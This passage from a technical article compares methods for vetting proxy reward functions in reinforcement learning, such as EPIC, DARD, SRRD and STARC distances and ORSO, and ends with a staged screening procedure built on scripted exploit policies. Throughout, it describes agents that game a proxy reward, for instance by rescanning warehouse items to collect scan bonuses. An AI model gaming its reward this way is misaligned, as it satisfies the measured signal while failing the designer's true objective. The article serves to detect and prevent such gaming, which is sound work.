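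Gleave and colleagues also tried correlating the returns of whole episodes, which is closer to how a screen works. On a simple task with varying starting positions, this method gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards. Shaping changes an episode's return by an amount that depends on where the episode starts, and this can obscure the real differences between rewards. Running every script from the same starting states, as with shared seeds, removes that part of the error.

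### Later distances

EPIC's averages include moves between states that no single action connects. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A learned reward can have any value for such a move, since nothing like it occurred in training. The paper's distance, DARD, uses a model of the environment to average only over moves that are possible or nearly so.

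The change mattered in a simulated robot-arm task. With samples from random actions, EPIC rated a reward learned from preferences (0.165) as slightly closer to the true reward than one learned from reward labels (0.182). But agents trained on the preference-based reward scored 32.8, while those trained on the label-based reward scored 82.3. DARD correctly rated the label-based reward (0.050) as closer than the preference-based one (0.064). However, DARD assumes that the environment will behave the same way after deployment. Wulfe and colleagues also found it sensitive to noise when neighbouring transitions all have similar rewards, as happens with short time steps and a smooth reward.

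The sample may be missing even moves that are possible. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, point out that a 10×10 grid has at least 10,000 pairs of starting and ending states, while an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 different transitions. In a small example, EPIC's first step should give the same value for every shaped version of a reward, but the values had a standard deviation of 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing.

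Their distance, SRRD, computes its averages from transitions in the sample and adds terms to cancel the leftover shaping. In tests on two 20×20 environments, it recognised equivalent rewards from fewer transitions than EPIC or DARD needed. Nyanhongo and colleagues suggest using such distances to screen rewards before training, and SRRD would suit the narrow data that scripts produce. Their main experiments tested whether it could recognise equivalent rewards and tell agents apart by their rewards, but did not test whether it could predict how a trained agent would behave.

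*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) has the closest connection to ranking reversals. It objects that EPIC's guarantee covers only the best policies and compares the loss with the size of the reward. It argues for comparing the loss instead with the gap between the best and worst possible true returns. If that gap is 10 points, losing 9 is serious however large the individual rewards are.

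STARC metrics are a family of distances between reward functions that give upper and lower bounds on the worst reversal. Suppose the proxy scores policy B at least as high as policy A, although A has the higher true return. The difference in their true returns, as a share of the range between the highest and lowest true returns any policy can get, is at most a constant times the STARC distance. For any two rewards, some such pair of policies differs by at least a smaller constant times the distance. The distance is zero only if the rewards rank all policies identically. STARC therefore limits the size of the worst reversal without identifying the policies involved. A screen identifies particular reversals but can't show how much worse others might be.

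Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation between distance and the true return lost was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the comparable version of STARC. Estimates in larger environments are much rougher. In a robot-arm task, a reward that differed from the true one only by shaping should have been at distance 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second target and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward, so the three rewards were still ranked in the right order.

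Nyanhongo and colleagues object to the amount of computation STARC needs, because one way of removing shaping requires the expected return of some fixed policy from every state. This objection is weaker when the reward is a weighted sum of features, because the designer can estimate the policy's feature totals from each state once and reuse them for every set of weights.

The larger obstacle is that all these distances need a reference reward with a value for every sampled transition. A designer who has one can often train on it and skip the proxy. But some true rewards are slow or expensive to obtain, such as an expert's judgement. For these, Gleave and colleagues suggest querying the true reward a limited number of times and fitting a stand-in. If the stand-in is within ε of the true reward, any candidate's distance from the true reward exceeds its distance from the stand-in by at most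 ε. A fixed-policy screen needs much less, since the designer only has to know that delivering dirt is better than covering it.

### Ranking policies made from recorded behaviour

*Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (Wang, Ou and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents a test that needs neither a reference reward nor training an agent on the candidate reward. The designer supplies pairs of trajectories that start in the same state and says which of each pair is better. The method then builds its own list of fixed policies.

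1. Train a policy to imitate the worse trajectories.
2. From the better trajectories, estimate how good each action is for an agent that behaves like the expert afterwards.
3. Shift the policy gradually towards the actions with higher estimates, and save several versions along the way. Wang and colleagues prove that each version is better than the last if the estimates are exact and the better trajectories come from an optimal expert.
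4. Run the saved policies, rank them by their returns under the candidate reward, and calculate the rank correlation with the known order.

A score of 1 means the candidate ranks all the saved policies correctly. In a grid with a key and a door, the true reward and a shaped version of it both scored 0.98. Adding a small bonus for an unrelated goal lowered the score to 0.64, and a large bonus lowered it to 0.48. A constant reward scored −0.94, probably because better policies finish sooner and collect it for fewer steps. An earlier measure, which only checks whether the candidate ranks the better trajectories above the worse ones, gave a perfect 1 to every reward except the constant one.

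This suggests that a screen should include policies of middling competence as well as good and useless ones. But the saved policies all lie on a path from poor imitation to expert behaviour, and none is designed to exploit the reward. A proxy could score close to 1 and still have a serious exploit away from that path. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a high score validates a reward only for behaviour that the recorded trajectories cover. Their policies would therefore work better alongside scripts written to exploit the reward than in place of them.

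### Dividing a training budget

The next method, which takes more compute, is to train agents on several candidates but stop early on the poor ones. *ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a bandit problem, in which a gambler must learn which of several slot machines pays best while playing them. Each candidate reward has its own agent. ORSO repeatedly chooses one agent, trains it for about a hundredth of a full run, measures its performance on the task reward, and uses the result to choose the next.

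Zhang and colleagues tested ORSO on six simulated control tasks, with budgets of 5, 10 or 15 full training runs shared among 4, 8 or 16 candidate reward functions written by a language model. They compared it with a strategy that trained every candidate for the same length of time. At the largest budget, ORSO's agents earned 56% more task reward on average than the comparison strategy's. In some tasks, ORSO on one graphics processor matched the performance of a human-designed reward about as quickly as the comparison strategy did on eight.

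Early results can mislead because one reward may produce quick progress and then stall, while another starts slowly and ends higher. The rule that worked best in ORSO keeps training each candidate until its accumulated shortfall is as large as the leader's, which gives slow starters more time than a greedy rule would. But the sharper of the study's guarantees assumes that one candidate has the highest cumulative score at every stage, so it doesn't cover cases where an early leader is overtaken.

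ORSO also needs a task reward that it can measure during training. It selects agents by their task reward, so a candidate reward that its agent learns to game will lose to one that trains an agent to do the task. But the task reward can itself be a proxy. Zhang and colleagues note that it is hard to write a task reward for a qualitative goal, such as making a four-legged robot walk with a "nice" gait.

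Screening candidates first could leave more training for those that pass. With 96 candidates and a budget of 15 full training runs, an equal split gives each candidate about 16% of a run. If 17% passed the screen, as in the warehouse, the remaining 16 could each have about 94% of a run. This helps only if the screen rarely discards the best candidates, which ORSO did not test.

Some searches instead change the weights while an agent trains. An inner loop improves the policy under the current weighting, and an outer loop adjusts the weights to raise the task reward. This can find weightings that suit the training method as well as the task. However, each result depends on the weights the agent trained on earlier, so unlike a script's totals, it can't be reused to score other weightings.

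### Judging a reward by one trained agent

Full training is the only test here that shows what an agent learns, but Gleave and colleagues argue that it can still mislead. It gives a false negative when the reward is good but training fails, and a false positive when a bad reward happens to produce good behaviour in the environment where the designer tests it. For example, suppose the designer prefers destination A to B and B to C, but the proxy ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as it should, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst of the three.

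In one of their gridworlds, for example, two rewards give the same best policy when every move succeeds, so agents trained on them would look alike. When the agent sometimes slips, the best policy under one reward detours to avoid falling off a cliff, while the other reward gives no reason to detour. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27.

In a clearer case from the maze experiment, the two methods that learned rewards from demonstrations trained a policy alongside each reward. Those policies earned −5.4 and −5.1, about as much as an agent trained on the true reward, so a designer who judged the rewards by them would have approved both. But new agents trained from scratch on the finished rewards earned −27.3 and −30.7.

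Fixed policies can help with the diagnosis because the designer already has the intended script's proxy and true returns and can compare the trained agent's returns with them.

| Agent's proxy return | Agent's true return | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Higher | The reward worked for this agent in this environment |
| Higher | Lower | The agent is gaming the proxy |
| Lower | Lower | Training fell short, and the reward may or may not be at fault |
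| Lower | Higher | The proxy undervalues the agent's behaviour, so further training may make it worse |

The third row is the hardest to interpret because the agent might have had too little training or might have converged on an easy exploit that earns less reward than the task, as Metoyer's agents did with the reset action. Training again with more exploration, or from a recording of the intended script, can help distinguish these explanations.

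Once a trained agent has exposed a fault, the designer can repair the reward instead of discarding it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* keeps the original proxy and uses feedback to correct it. A correction based on one agent's behaviour can leave other exploits open, so designers should also test a repaired reward with new seeds and longer training before relying on it.

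### A staged procedure

The fast tests miss exploits that agents find, and the slow ones take too long to run on thousands of weightings, so it makes sense to use them in turn. No published study has tested the following sequence as a whole.

1. Write the scripts, record their feature totals, and screen all the candidate weightings.
2. Choose a varied sample of the weightings that passed. Add a few that failed, to estimate how many good ones the screen is discarding.
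3. Train an agent briefly on each, dividing the budget as ORSO does if the true objective is measurable during training.
4. Watch the episodes with the highest proxy reward. An average can hide an exploit that the agent has only just started to use, but the best episodes are where it will appear first.
5. When an episode shows a new exploit, save the agent's policy or write a script that copies it. Run this new fixed policy, record its totals, and screen every weighting again.
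6. Repeat until brief training stops producing new exploits. Then train fully on a few of the remaining weightings, with several seeds each.

The screen saves the most at the fifth step. In the warehouse with the removal penalty, 17% of the rectangle still passes, because the re-shelver limits *a* less tightly than the rescanner already does. Suppose the designer trains briefly at a = 0.2 and b = 2, and the agent learns to scan each item several times before shelving it. It makes 25 scans and shelves 7 items without breaking any. It scores 12 on the proxy, compared with 11 for the careful script, but its true value is 7, compared with the script's 9.

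The new policy collects 25a + 7 and the careful script 10a + 9, so the new policy scores higher whenever *a* is above 0.133. Adding its totals to the table cuts the share of weightings that pass from 17% to 8.3%, so training on one weighting has ruled out half of those that had passed.

The designer has to check a trained agent against the true objective before adding it to the policies to beat, a step that Abbeel and Ng's algorithm does not need. If the agent does the task better than the intended script, it should become the new intended policy, and weightings that the screen rejected because the old script was weak may then pass.

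Another drawback of this order is that brief training mostly reveals exploits that are easy to learn, and a larger or longer-trained agent may find others. So the designer also needs to inspect the best episodes from the full runs in the last step, and return to the table if they reveal a new exploit.

### Why the winning weights need fresh policies

After a few rounds, the surviving weightings have passed because the designer kept changing the weights or the list of policies until some did. Their success against those policies is therefore no longer independent evidence, and running more episodes doesn't change that.

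For example, the designer might choose a = 0.13, just inside the new limit, because a large scanning reward helps a new agent learn. The careful script then scores 10.3 and the rescanning agent 10.25, so the weighting passes. But an agent that fits in one more scan scores 10.38 and beats the careful script. The designer has fitted the weights to the exact number of scans in one recorded policy, and the exploit still works.

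As with the evolutionary search, the designer should hold some policies back for a final test. These should differ from the policies on the working list in more than their random seeds. A colleague who hasn't seen the scripts could write a few exploits, and the designer could save agents from a different training algorithm. Stronger and weaker versions of known exploits are easy to make, and they test for the kind of narrow pass in the example.

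If the chosen weighting fails against one of these policies, the designer can add that policy to the working list and search again. But that policy will then have influenced the weights and can no longer serve as a fresh test, so the final check needs new policies.

Passing such a check is still modest evidence. If ten fresh exploits were a random sample of all the exploits an agent might try, and none of them won, the true share of winning exploits could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. Nobody knows how to draw such a sample, and an agent in training follows whichever exploits the proxy rewards rather than trying them at random.
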